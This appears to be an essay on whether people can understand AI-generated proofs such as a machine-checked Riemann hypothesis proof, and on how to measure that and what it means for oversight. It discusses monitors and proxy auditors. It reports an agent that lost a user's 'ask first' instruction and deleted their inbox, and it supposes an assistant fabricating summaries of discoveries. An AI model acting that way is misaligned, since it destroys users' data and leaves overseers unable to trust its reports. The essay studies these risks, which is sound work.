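
The original proof fills 175,187 files. *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026) reports that only one of them contains comments. Alpöge first said that a version in ordinary mathematical prose was more than 250,000 pages long and too unreadable to post. He later called that number a joke, and *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages.

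Volunteers began to shorten the code at once. Jay reports that one project could remove only about 8 per cent by deleting code that the final theorems never used. Only 6.6 per cent of the code was needed for the final argument, but most of the rest built tools for it, including established theories that Mathlib had never contained. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two editions of a rewrite they had made with Claude. The table combines Jay's figures with those of the mathematician Paul-Olivier Dehaye in *News from the front lines of AI disruption* (2026).

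| Edition | Total lines |
|---|---|
| Original, 20 November | 17,507,967 |
| Original after trimming by volunteers, 26 November | 13,737,791 |
| Readable edition, 25 November | 477,927 |
| Compact edition, 25 November | about 113,000 |

The compact edition proves the same five theorems in less than a hundredth of the space, so most of the original length came from the way Alpöge and Claude had written the proof. Anyone who used the size of the file on 20 November to judge how far the mathematics was beyond human understanding would have greatly overestimated it, as the compact edition showed within a week.

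Jay estimates that the compact edition corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, assuming that the original corresponded to 250,000. If the original corresponded to 60,000 pages, the same calculation gives about 310. Neither figure is very reliable, because a line of tightly written code probably takes more explaining than a line of padding.

Progress then slowed. By 27 November volunteers had merged more than 2,000 further changes into the readable edition without making it shorter, and the number of declarations behind the final theorem had dropped by only 1.5 per cent. Dehaye thinks the effort is stuck and needs a new idea. He may be right, but he wrote this only two days after the rewrite appeared.

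### How far people can follow it

An illustrated atlas published by the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into three stages. The main object is a sum over primes with its expected size subtracted:

G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y log y + (1 + γ)y, summed over n ≤ y.

Here Λ(n) is log p if n is a power of a prime p and 0 otherwise, and γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. Each zero of the zeta function adds to G a wave whose height grows like y^β, where β is the real part of the zero. If every β is ½, all the waves grow like √y, and G(y) − log 2π stays within about 0.046√y of zero. A single zero with β above ½ would eventually push G far outside that band.

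The three stages are:

1. Arithmetic provides a ceiling. Certain combinations of these sums stay below x^(½+9ε), for any small ε, at every point x of arbitrarily late stretches of the number line.
2. Analysis turns the ceiling into a statement about zeros. A zero to the right of ½ would make the sums break through the ceiling somewhere in those stretches, so there is no such zero.
3. Symmetry finishes the proof. The zeros come in mirror-image pairs on either side of the line, so if there are none to the right, there are none to the left.

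A number theorist can follow the second and third stages, and Lean has checked them separately, with the ceiling as an assumption. All the difficulty is in the first stage, which relies on chains of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. A sum of length x needs a chain of about √x lifts, so a sum of length one million needs about a thousand in a row. In the announcement, quoted at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting chains of this length and writes that Claude "far outpaced" him towards the end.

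People have started to write explanations, but they get stuck at the first stage. Rubinstein's 265-page draft, dated 22 November and written with Claude and two other AI systems, deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality. It then reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2 December 2026) gives a much shorter derivation that follows Sernau's simplification and Rubinstein's draft. Holtz says in the abstract that the paper does not derive the key arithmetic bound.

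So people can explain how the proof ends but can't yet fully explain why the ceiling holds. They had been trying for only twelve days. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, compares the proof to Move 37, AlphaGo's famous surprise move in its match against Lee Sedol. But the proof will take far longer to absorb than a new Go move, which a player can try out the same evening.

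There is some reason to expect that specialists will come to understand the proof. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's remark that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years. The neuroscientist Tony Zador, who is not a mathematician, writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that it needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as anyone can yet tell. If so, people already understand the parts individually, but it is unclear whether anyone can hold enough of them in mind at once to see why they work together.

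### Proofs that people have made their own

Claude had produced a smaller result about the same zeros in August. Anthropic describes it as an unintended by-product of a request to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman studied Claude's work to understand it, and published a proof that more than two thirds of the zeros are simple (each counts only once) and lie on the critical line. The previous record for the proportion of zeros on the line was slightly more than 5/12.

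Other mathematicians soon followed up on this result. *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) cites a new proof by Lamzouri from September and a paper by Knausgård from October that raises the figure to 67.35 per cent. In November, Ye's *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line* (2026) gave another proof, based on older papers by Bombieri and by Murty and Zaharescu. Ye asks whether someone could have combined those papers to get the result 26 years before Claude did. The November proof of the Riemann hypothesis has since made part of this work redundant by putting every non-trivial zero on the line, but the hypothesis doesn't imply that the zeros are simple.

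Matrix multiplication is a similar case. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers by the school method takes about n³ steps, and decades of research had brought the exponent down to about 2.37. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) reports that OpenAI published an AI-generated method in October that needs only about n^2.25 steps. For n = 10,000, ignoring constant factors, that is a billion steps instead of a trillion. Outside researchers have since independently proved that the method works. In November OpenAI added a proof that no method can do better, with the exponent checked in Lean.

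A new proof of a theorem doesn't show that anyone understood the old one. The ingredients of Ye's proof were all in the human literature, and someone might have found them knowing only that the theorem was true. But legibility matters mainly because people want to know why a result holds and what else they can do with it, and a proof of their own gives them that.

A short artifact may also leave people without an explanation. In July, as Monash Lens reported in *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* (2026), Alpöge used an earlier Claude model to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and announced it in a casual post. According to the conjecture, if a determinant calculated from a polynomial map's derivatives is a nonzero constant, then another polynomial map undoes the first. A reader can confirm a counterexample by calculating the determinant and checking that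 the map sends two different points to the same point. This proves the conjecture false but doesn't explain why such maps exist or how to find more.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solve or make progress on more than 370 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026).

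According to Buzzard's post, about 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with machine-checkable code. That is some 325, and somebody has to read the other nearly 400 to know whether they are right. Poor writing does more harm in these than in the Riemann proof, because a reader who can't follow them can't be sure they are correct.

Landymore describes the proofs as largely incomprehensible and far too long, and reports that many mathematicians were angry at being left to check work that the company had neither edited nor reviewed thoroughly. According to Torres's summary of *Quanta*, most of OpenAI's results came from single prompts, whereas the Riemann proof took months of expert guidance from Alpöge. The Riemann proof was still no easier to read on the day it appeared.

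Verified results can arrive faster than people absorb them. The Lean community checked the Riemann proof in one day, but Scott Aaronson, in a post that Torres summarises, expects distilling its ideas to take years. This backlog is not evidence that people will never understand the proofs. The August theorem had a new proof within about a month, and if Deutsch is right that people are universal explainers, the other theorems will eventually get new proofs too.

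### What it takes to comprehend a proof

Stan Letovsky wrote a doctoral thesis in the 1980s on what it means to understand a program. His software searched a program for patterns from a library and replaced each with a reference to its library entry. He hoped the result would be shorter and easier to understand, because it would consist of things the reader already knew. *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (Letovsky, 2026) applies the ideas in the thesis to proofs.

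By analogy, he suggests that a proof is easier to understand the shorter it is relative to a shared library of definitions and theorems. A proof that mentions groups doesn't have to explain what a group is. Removing repetition also helps. If the same 100-line argument occurs 50 times, stating it once and referring to it 50 times turns 5,000 lines into about 150. An AI that doesn't do this will write the long version, which is just as correct.

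Letovsky's account fits what happened to the Riemann proof. Much of the proof's bulk consisted of theories missing from the library, and a rewrite then removed most of that bulk. The account also explains why one reader can follow a proof that another cannot, because the relevant library is the set of theories each reader already knows. Few people know both theta lifts and classical analytic number theory.

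Size can't be the only criterion. Sernau's readable edition is about four times as long as the compact one because its makers gave it a clearer structure and added documentation. Dehaye finds even the shortened proof inelegant. Letovsky allows for other criteria and notes that comprehensibility may differ from insight. A reader might recognise every pattern in a proof and still not see why anyone would put them in that order.

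### Whether a proof has to be understood

On the day the proof was announced, the Association for Human Mathematics objected that no human could claim to understand the document or take responsibility for it (*AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The association values the hypothesis for guiding the development of large areas of mathematics, and argues that the proof doesn't advance understanding in the way the earlier human work did. It also said that no mathematician could confirm the proof with full certainty. The next day's checks largely answer that last objection, since few long human proofs have been checked as thoroughly.

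De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that proofs are special because they give people a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it. A mathematician can, in principle, go through the argument alone, but only if the proof is intelligible and can be shared. Many mathematicians regard formal proofs as the ideal because a machine can check them without understanding anything. De Toffoli and Duede think the flood of AI-generated formal proofs should prompt a new ideal, in which a proof must also give people insight.

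The argument about trust is weaker than the one about insight. Anyone with a suitable computer can download the Riemann proof and run a checker on it without taking Alpöge's word or Claude's. They do have to trust the checker and the hardware, but a mathematician who reads a long proof alone has to trust their own concentration, which is probably less reliable. De Toffoli and Duede are right that insight is missing. But if insight were part of what "proof" means, the same code would not have been a proof in November and would become one on the day somebody explained it well. It seems more natural to say that the proof existed all along and that people came to understand it later.

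William Thurston's *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) avoids this dispute about the word. Thurston thought the purpose of mathematics was human understanding, and that theorems were one way to achieve it. He thought the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem was controversial because people wanted to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true, and much less because they doubted the proof was correct. David Bessis, who follows Thurston, also regards understanding as the real product of mathematics.

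Thurston had also seen results arrive too fast. As a young man he proved a series of striking theorems about foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers, and wrote them up in a daunting style. Within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the subject, although plenty of interesting questions remained. He concluded that they had needed his ways of thinking more than his theorems. If AI proofs have the same effect, people could stop learning from a field long before it exceeds their abilities, because they no longer see a point in entering it.

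Others answer that truth comes first and explanation can follow. The Lean and Mathlib communities congratulated Alpöge and look forward to the work of explaining the new ideas. A theorem is also useful before anyone understands its proof. In 1976 Gary Miller found a fast test for whether a number is prime, but he could guarantee that it never errs only by assuming the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The new proof proves that hypothesis, so people can rely on the test without knowing what a theta lift is. People can therefore use a *theorem* elsewhere even when they can't use the *idea* behind it, but only being able to use the idea counts towards legibility.

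The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof, falls somewhere between these positions. Huxiu notes that the institute's rules require formal publication, at least two years of public scrutiny and general acceptance among mathematicians. Konstantin Kakaes of *Quanta*, again in Torres's summary, expected mathematicians would probably accept a verified proof before anyone understood it.

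### Whether models learn from the proofs

Lean can't be the observer for whom these proofs are open-ended, because no sequence of proofs is learnable to it. It keeps nothing from one proof to the next, like a model that has finished training and evaluates artifacts one at a time.

A *growing library* comes closer. The following measure adapts the compression version of the definition and is not taken from the literature. Let L(t,T) be the number of characters in the shortest formal proof of theorem T, including its statement, when the library contains the first t results. Adding a result never makes L larger, because a proof can ignore it, but learnability requires each addition to shorten every later proof. That would fail if two results were unrelated, though the softer version of the condition might hold in a field whose theorems build on one another.

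Novelty, by contrast, is guaranteed in any endless stream of different theorems. Only finitely many texts have at most a given number of characters, so only finitely many theorems have proofs that short from any fixed library. The stream must therefore keep producing theorems that need longer proofs, even if all of them are trivial, such as statements that larger and larger numbers are even. If AI mathematics is open-ended by this measure in any interesting sense, it is because of learnability.

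The Riemann proof gives an idea of how much a library could shorten later proofs. If the final argument made up 6.6 per cent of the original 17.5 million lines, a second theorem that needed all the same tools and an equally long final argument would take about 1.2 million new lines. *Compression is all you need* (Aksenov and colleagues, 2026), which Letovsky cites, finds that interesting theorems are rare among all possible ones and stand out by how much they compress the search for further results. An AI observer could use that compression to judge interest without copying human taste.

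But a library doesn't look for proofs, so the observer would have to be a model that uses one. There is some evidence that models build on earlier AI proofs. Alpöge's timeline, which Mowshowitz describes, begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends with the generalised Riemann hypothesis on 16 November. OpenAI's result was a version of an argument that Stepanov had used on a simpler relative of the hypothesis, and Alpöge calls his own proof a descendant of Stepanov's. So one company's AI result became the starting point for another's in 41 days. Claude also helped to rewrite the Riemann proof and to draft Rubinstein's account of it.

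These cases show that AI proofs can be useful in later work that involves models. They don't show how much the model learned, because Alpöge chose the direction and may have been the one who saw how to use the October result. To find out, researchers could give a model a set of new problems three times: once with no AI proofs from 2026, once with the first half of them in order, and once with all of them. If the model can learn from the proofs, its predictions of the later proofs should improve each time. A fourth run, with an equal amount of unrelated mathematics, would show whether the improvement came from these proofs or just from having more text.

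## Which observer should count

Suppose an experiment like this showed that a model kept learning from the proofs of 2026 while mathematicians fell further behind. Under the definition, AI mathematics would be open-ended to the model but not to the mathematicians, and both verdicts would be correct. Anyone deciding whether to fund, use or stop such a system would still need to know which verdict to act on. The observer that counts could be people, any observer at all, a model that judges on people's behalf, or a person and a model working together as one observer.

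### People first

Hughes and colleagues call people the "pre-eminent" class of observers. One reason is that AI research is supposed to produce things of value to people, and a system that aims at human interests has far less to search through than one that accepts any kind of novelty. The other reason is safety, because nobody can direct or correct an open-ended system without at least partly understanding the significance of what it produces. As artifacts become more complex, people lose that understanding and can no longer give informed oversight. Hughes and colleagues add that the system would then also stop being open-ended to people.

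The safety argument is persuasive, but it depends more on legibility than on open-endedness. Someone who learns to predict a system without knowing why it works, as in the sugar factory, is poorly equipped to correct it, even if it remains open-ended to them. People can also safely rely on some things they don't understand, such as a fast primality test whose guarantee rests on a machine-checked theorem. Understanding matters most where no checker exists, as with an economic policy or an AI agent's long-term plan.

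A claim that a system is open-ended to people should also specify which people. Hughes and colleagues allow groups such as companies and governments to be observers, and a few specialists may understand an artifact that the government responsible for regulating it does not. For oversight, someone with the power to act must understand the artifact or have reason to trust advisers who do.

### Any observer at all

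Hughes and colleagues still allow anything to be an observer. They want the definition to cover biological evolution, which has no special connection with human interests, and AI systems that exceed human abilities. They also want to ask whether a system is open-ended to any observer at all, as they do with television static.

The best argument for letting any observer count is that a definition restricted to people couldn't express the worry that AI will outpace them. Admitting every observer is also compatible with putting people first, because describing a system and deciding whether to trust it are different tasks. The danger is in leaving the observer unstated, because even counting upward is open-ended to a simple enough observer, and a company could then truthfully advertise almost any system as open-ended.

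### A model as deputy

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) warns that using human judgement to steer an open-ended search can be too expensive, and suggests testing whether models of human preferences could guide it instead. *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026) describes layered oversight, in which cheap monitors screen every artifact and pass the worrying ones to more capable, more expensive supervisors.

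A model can serve as a proxy observer from day to day while people outside the system set its standards and audit its judgments. This is probably the only practical option for a system that produces thousands of artifacts a day, but it works only if people notice when the model's judgments drift from their own.

An audit can detect a general decline in a proxy's agreement with people using fairly few human judgments. Suppose the proxy used to agree with people about 80 per cent of artifacts and now agrees about 70 per cent. If people judge a random sample of 100 and report a decline when the proxy agrees with them on 73 or fewer, they will catch the decline about three times in four. If nothing has changed, they will raise a false alarm about one time in twenty. But if the proxy makes a disastrous mistake about one artifact in a thousand, a sample of 100 has only about a 10 per cent chance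 of including one.

The audit also depends on people being able to judge the artifacts in the sample. Once they can't, their disagreement with the proxy might mean that the proxy has drifted or that they have misunderstood the artifacts, and they can't tell which from the audit. A proxy can therefore extend human oversight to more artifacts than people have time to judge, but it can't as easily extend oversight to artifacts they don't understand.

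Agreement can be misleading too. Sheth and colleagues warn that people's preferences may adapt to what machines produce, rather than the reverse. An audit would then show good agreement because people's preferences had changed. One precaution would be to keep some old artifacts with their original human verdicts and have new auditors judge the same artifacts.

A proxy meant to select artifacts that people can learn from also needs to predict what people find hard. An article in The Decoder on AI's "curse of knowledge" describes a test of more than 20 language models, including GPT-5. The models could answer exam questions that students get wrong, but were poor at judging which questions students would find difficult.

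Soós, Jiang and Wu (2026), in *KnowledgeGain*, ran into the same problem when they used a language model to simulate readers of science news. Asked directly, the model answered far more accurately than real readers and never answered "I do not know". Telling it to play a certain kind of reader made little difference. They got closer to human behaviour by making the model write down what a reader might remember and answer from those notes alone, with "I do not know" as an option. They also adjusted the simulator to match real readers' answers. Real readers learned more from articles chosen with the simulator than from those of a strong baseline.

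So data from people can make a poor proxy useful. But the data cover only artifacts that people have already tried to learn from, and an open-ended system keeps producing new ones.

### A person with an assistant

A person could use a model to help them judge, rather than delegate the judgement to it. Mathematicians already rely on notebooks, computers and colleagues, and nobody says this disqualifies them as observers. If Hughes and colleagues accept a company as one observer, a person with a model should qualify too. The pair might keep learning from a system long after the person alone would have given up.

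When a person and an AI assistant act as one observer, it is hard to tell which of them is learning. If the assistant can predict the next artifact by itself and the person reads out its answer, the pair predicts well even though the person has learned nothing. An experimenter therefore has to test the person alone as well as the pair.

*Learning in Human-AI Collaboration* distinguishes learning *from* an AI, which improves a person's own later decisions, from learning *about* it, which improves their sense of when to take its advice. In its experiment, 288 people predicted house prices with the help of different models. Transparent models, especially those that used few factors, helped people learn from the AI. Black-box models and more complicated transparent ones helped them learn about it. Someone who has learned about an AI in this sense may work very well with it and still understand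 little about house prices.

Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to help people decide whether a short text came from a person or an AI. The human texts were Reddit posts from before the release of ChatGPT, and GPT-5.4 wrote a counterpart to each. The model's explanations listed features to look for and were not supposed to give a verdict.

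Shu and colleagues first collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers, who read explanations by ordinary language models. The volunteers were right 51.3 per cent of the time, hardly better than tossing a coin. These decisions then served to train a simulator, which estimates how likely a person is to decide correctly after reading a given text and explanation. If that probability is q, the model that writes the explanations receives the reward

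r = max(1 + log q, −5).

The reward is 1 when the simulator gives a probability (q) of 1 that a person will decide correctly. It falls steeply as q approaches zero, so explanations that would mislead nearly everyone get the lowest reward. On new texts, the simulator correctly predicted 71 per cent of individual decisions, compared with about 60 per cent for always guessing that the person would answer "human".

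In a randomised experiment with people, the trained model's explanations led to an estimated accuracy of 63.7 per cent, 8 to 12 per cent ahead of the alternatives. These included a model trained to detect AI text and one trained to write explanations that an AI judge preferred. Training for the effect on people evidently works better than training for either of those goals.

But people reached 63.7 per cent accuracy with an explanation in front of them, which doesn't show that they had become better at spotting AI text. The training rewarded any wording that steered people to the right answer. Language models are good at this task, so the model might convey its own verdict through its choice of features. An experimenter could test whether people had learned to spot AI text by giving the same people new texts without explanations.

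### Learning the summary

Even a person who does learn may not be learning about the artifacts. If an assistant summarises every artifact, the person observes the sequence of summaries instead, which could be novel and learnable even if the artifacts were neither. At the extreme, the assistant could ignore the artifacts and make up an engrossing series of discoveries. The experimenter should therefore score the person's predictions against the artifacts.

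The knowledge test in *KnowledgeGain* shows how easily a measure can miss this. Thirty students answered six questions about a research topic before and after reading a news article, an abstract or a social media post. News articles and abstracts taught them much more than posts did. But the researchers had generated the questions from the abstracts, so a student could get full marks without being able to follow the paper. Soós and colleagues acknowledge that the score measures comprehension of particular claims, not scientific understanding in general.

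Kim and Lee's translator rewrites a model's solution in a form that is easier to check. They call the translation faithful if it gives the same final answer as the original. It did so 99.8 per cent of the time, but its reasoning could be quite different. This may not matter in mathematics, since any valid proof of a theorem is worth having. It matters a great deal when people want to know why an AI agent acted as it did, because a convincing argument for the action needn't be the agent's reason.

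*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found a related problem with models trained to explain their own behaviour. Other models, ranging from the fairly small Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, used these explanations to predict how the original model would respond if its input changed. The explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones worse, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often false. If people respond similarly, those who know least about an artifact will gain most from a flawed explanation and will be least able to see its flaws.

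### Understanding afterwards is not foresight

So far the argument has assumed that people can oversee what they understand. But they may understand an artifact only after it appears, which can be too late. Sheth and colleagues make timing part of their definition of safety. They adopt the definition by Hughes and colleagues, with an observer whose predictive state after the first t artifacts is M_t. If h(A_T) is the harm that a future artifact A_T would do, the observer's estimate of its risk is

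R_t(A_T) = E[h(A_T) | M_t].

The artifact counts as acceptably safe at time t if this estimate is no greater than some threshold ε. Certification fails over time if there is a later artifact A_T* such that

R_t(A_T) ≤ ε and R_t(A_T*) > ε.

Finding one artifact safe does not guarantee that later ones will be safe, so testing an open-ended system once, before release, is not enough.

Both estimates use what the observer knows at time t, so the formula covers only cases where the observer can already see that A_T* is too risky. It leaves out the more worrying case, where an artifact looks safe at time t but proves dangerous once the observer understands it.

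For example, suppose one future artifact in a thousand will do 100 units of harm and the rest will do none, and the observer can't yet tell them apart. It estimates the risk of each at 0.1, so if ε is 0.2, they all pass. After the observer has studied the actual artifacts, its estimate falls to 0 for the harmless ones and rises to 100 for any harmful one. If the cases are independent, the chance that a thousand artifacts include at least one harmful one is 63 per cent. Harm can therefore occur even though the observer made no mistake and eventually understood every artifact.

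Novelty makes this kind of ignorance hard to avoid. In the first table of losses, ℓ(t,T) = T − t, an observer who keeps up has a loss of 1 on the next artifact but a loss of 10 on the tenth one ahead. If a regulator needs ten artifacts' notice to write new rules, only the loss of 10 matters. Similarly, the student who knows only Newton can eventually understand quantum mechanics but can't predict it. So even if every artifact is completely legible to people, that doesn't let them foresee later ones.

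An observer with full foresight, like the alien who knows everything about aircraft, would not find the system open-ended. A better-informed model might warn people about artifacts that would otherwise surprise them, but people would again be relying on a model to observe on their behalf.

Sheth and colleagues describe a real failure that was easy to understand afterwards. A user had told an agent running on the OpenClaw software to ask before acting on emails. When the agent's working memory filled up, the software condensed the contents and dropped that instruction. The agent began deleting the user's inbox, and the user couldn't stop it remotely.

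Sheth and colleagues conclude that open-ended systems are intrinsically unpredictable and that this limits people's ability to anticipate harm. The conclusion is right as a warning but too strong as a general rule, because an artifact can be hard to predict without its harm being hard to predict. For example, nobody knows what strategy a Go program will find next, except that it will consist of placing stones on a board. People can also sometimes contain what they can't foresee, and Sheth and colleagues recommend restricting what such systems can do in the real world while oversight methods improve.

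They also suggest a complexity budget to limit how much successive artifacts may change. For the system that produced 12 ideas a year when people could master only 4, a limit of 4 would stop the delay from growing but would give up two thirds of the output. Sheth and colleagues argue that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety always makes the third worse. This can be true only of systems that are already well designed. Fixing the bug that lost the email instruction, for example, would have made the agent safer without making it noticeably slower or less inventive.

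### Creativity and control

Ecoffet and colleagues had described the underlying tension six years earlier. In ordinary machine learning, a designer specifies a goal and the program searches for a way to reach it. The designer of an open-ended system sets up incentives and an environment and sees what emerges, much like an economic regulator. Small initial changes may have large, unforeseeable effects on the outcome.

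Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish what the designer wants, what the search rewards, and what the resulting agents come to want. Evolution rewards survival and reproduction, but it produced people who use birth control. Ecoffet and colleagues don't regard this divergence as simply a failure, because much of what people value, such as art and justice, comes from pursuing ends other than reproduction. A designer who suppressed every such divergence might also suppress creativity.

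The evidence they collect on whether people can steer open-ended processes is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes within 30 generations, but the cane toads that people released in Australia to control pests did not control them and did great damage to wildlife. They offer few confident recommendations and propose experiments. In one, researchers would run a search for a while, copy it, and continue the copies with different random seeds. If the copies soon diverged, even an observer who knew the system's rules and entire history could foresee only a range of outcomes. The result would give an upper limit on foresight before anyone tested a person or a model.

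### How to measure legibility to people

The simplest test is to have people study some artifacts and predict others they haven't seen. Nobody can unlearn an artifact, so an experimenter would randomly assign people to groups that study, say, none, ten or twenty of the earlier artifacts, and ask every group to predict the same later ones. If the questions offer two choices, detecting an improvement from 50 to 60 per cent correct takes about 385 independent answers per group. With far fewer answers, failing to find an improvement would not show that people had stopped learning.

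Researchers who study explanations already use similar tests. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* distinguishes predicting a model's output for a given input from predicting how the output would change if the input changed. The second kind of prediction is probably the better test of understanding, because a person who has only memorised typical outputs will struggle with it. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests in two phases whether people predict a model's behaviour better after reading its explanations.

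*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) adds a delayed test, which shows whether people retain what they learn. Its participants studied how a robot chooses its actions. Those who mostly tried to work out the robot's goals and costs did better than most others, both immediately and later. But participants chose how to reason, so the best learners may have been more likely to choose this approach.

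Prediction alone doesn't establish legibility, so people should also have to use what they have learned. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, measure this by comparing two groups on new problems:

E = (average score after studying the machine's explanation) − (average score after studying examples alone).

If E is positive, the machine has taught people something they didn't learn from the examples. In the experiment, people learned to choose the most informative test for finding a fault in an electrical circuit. They then worked on new circuits, blocked water pipes and a search through an ordered list, which all require the same strategy. Among 144 participants, explanations written by language models gave no significant advantage on any of the three tasks.

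Other language models had rated these explanations above the handwritten templates that had successfully taught people in earlier studies. The new explanations were longer and better organised but apparently harder to use, so legibility to people has to be tested with people. In an exploratory analysis, short explanations by experts did help the participants who had started well.

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, use a weak model as a cheaper substitute for human readers. They give it part of a stronger model's written reasoning and test whether it can finish the problem. Across 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 models, reasoning from more accurate models tended to help the weak model less (a correlation of −0.39), although two of the four most accurate models were among the three most helpful. The method can show whether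 reasoning leaves out steps that a weaker reader needs, but a small language model may need different steps from a person.

*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) is the best example of measuring several things separately. Its 1,155 participants moved through networks of links that added or subtracted points. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach large rewards, but only one of 600 people in populations without machines found it alone.

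In 15 other populations, three of the eight players in the first generation were programs that had discovered the strategy. Each later generation consisted only of people, who could choose a player from the previous generation to learn from. In 9 of these populations, people still used the strategy in the last generation, four generations after the programs. Every network was new, so they couldn't have been copying particular moves.

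Brinkmann and colleagues recorded how many points people earned, how often they chose the machine's move, and whether they could state the strategy in writing. About 30 to 50 per cent of people in each later generation of the mixed populations mentioned the deliberate losses. Some of the others may have used the strategy without being able to describe it. The strategy can be stated in a sentence, so teaching it is much easier than teaching AlphaZero's chess to grandmasters. But the experiment's design would suit harder material, because it shows whether a discovery survives among people after the machine is gone.

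The quality of the teaching also affects the result. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial in which 165 British pupils received help with mathematics. After help from a model trained to teach, they solved the first problem of the next topic 66.2 per cent of the time, compared with 60.7 per cent after help from human tutors and 56.2 per cent after written hints. The 95 per cent interval for the model's lead over the tutors runs from −1.4 to +12.4 percentage points, and human tutors checked every message the model sent. The trial therefore shows that a supervised model can teach about as well as a person. However, the supervisors already understood the mathematics, and nobody could check a model's lessons in this way if it were teaching a discovery that no person yet understood.

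Finally, researchers should report a separate time horizon for each observer. The numbers below are invented to show how to read such a report.

| Observer | Help allowed during the test | Time horizon (artifacts) |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | None | 12 |
| Team of specialists | Notes and discussion | 40 |
| Model | Earlier artifacts in its input | 100 |
| Newcomer with the model as assistant | The model's explanations and answers | 100 |
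| Newcomer taught by the model | None | 15 |

If a report gave only the fourth row, the assistant would seem to have extended a person's horizon from 12 to 100. But the last row shows that the person's own horizon grew by only 3, and the model reaches 100 without any person. In this case the specialists would be better overseers than the assisted newcomer up to the fortieth artifact. Beyond that, nobody could check the model's account by predicting the artifacts unaided.
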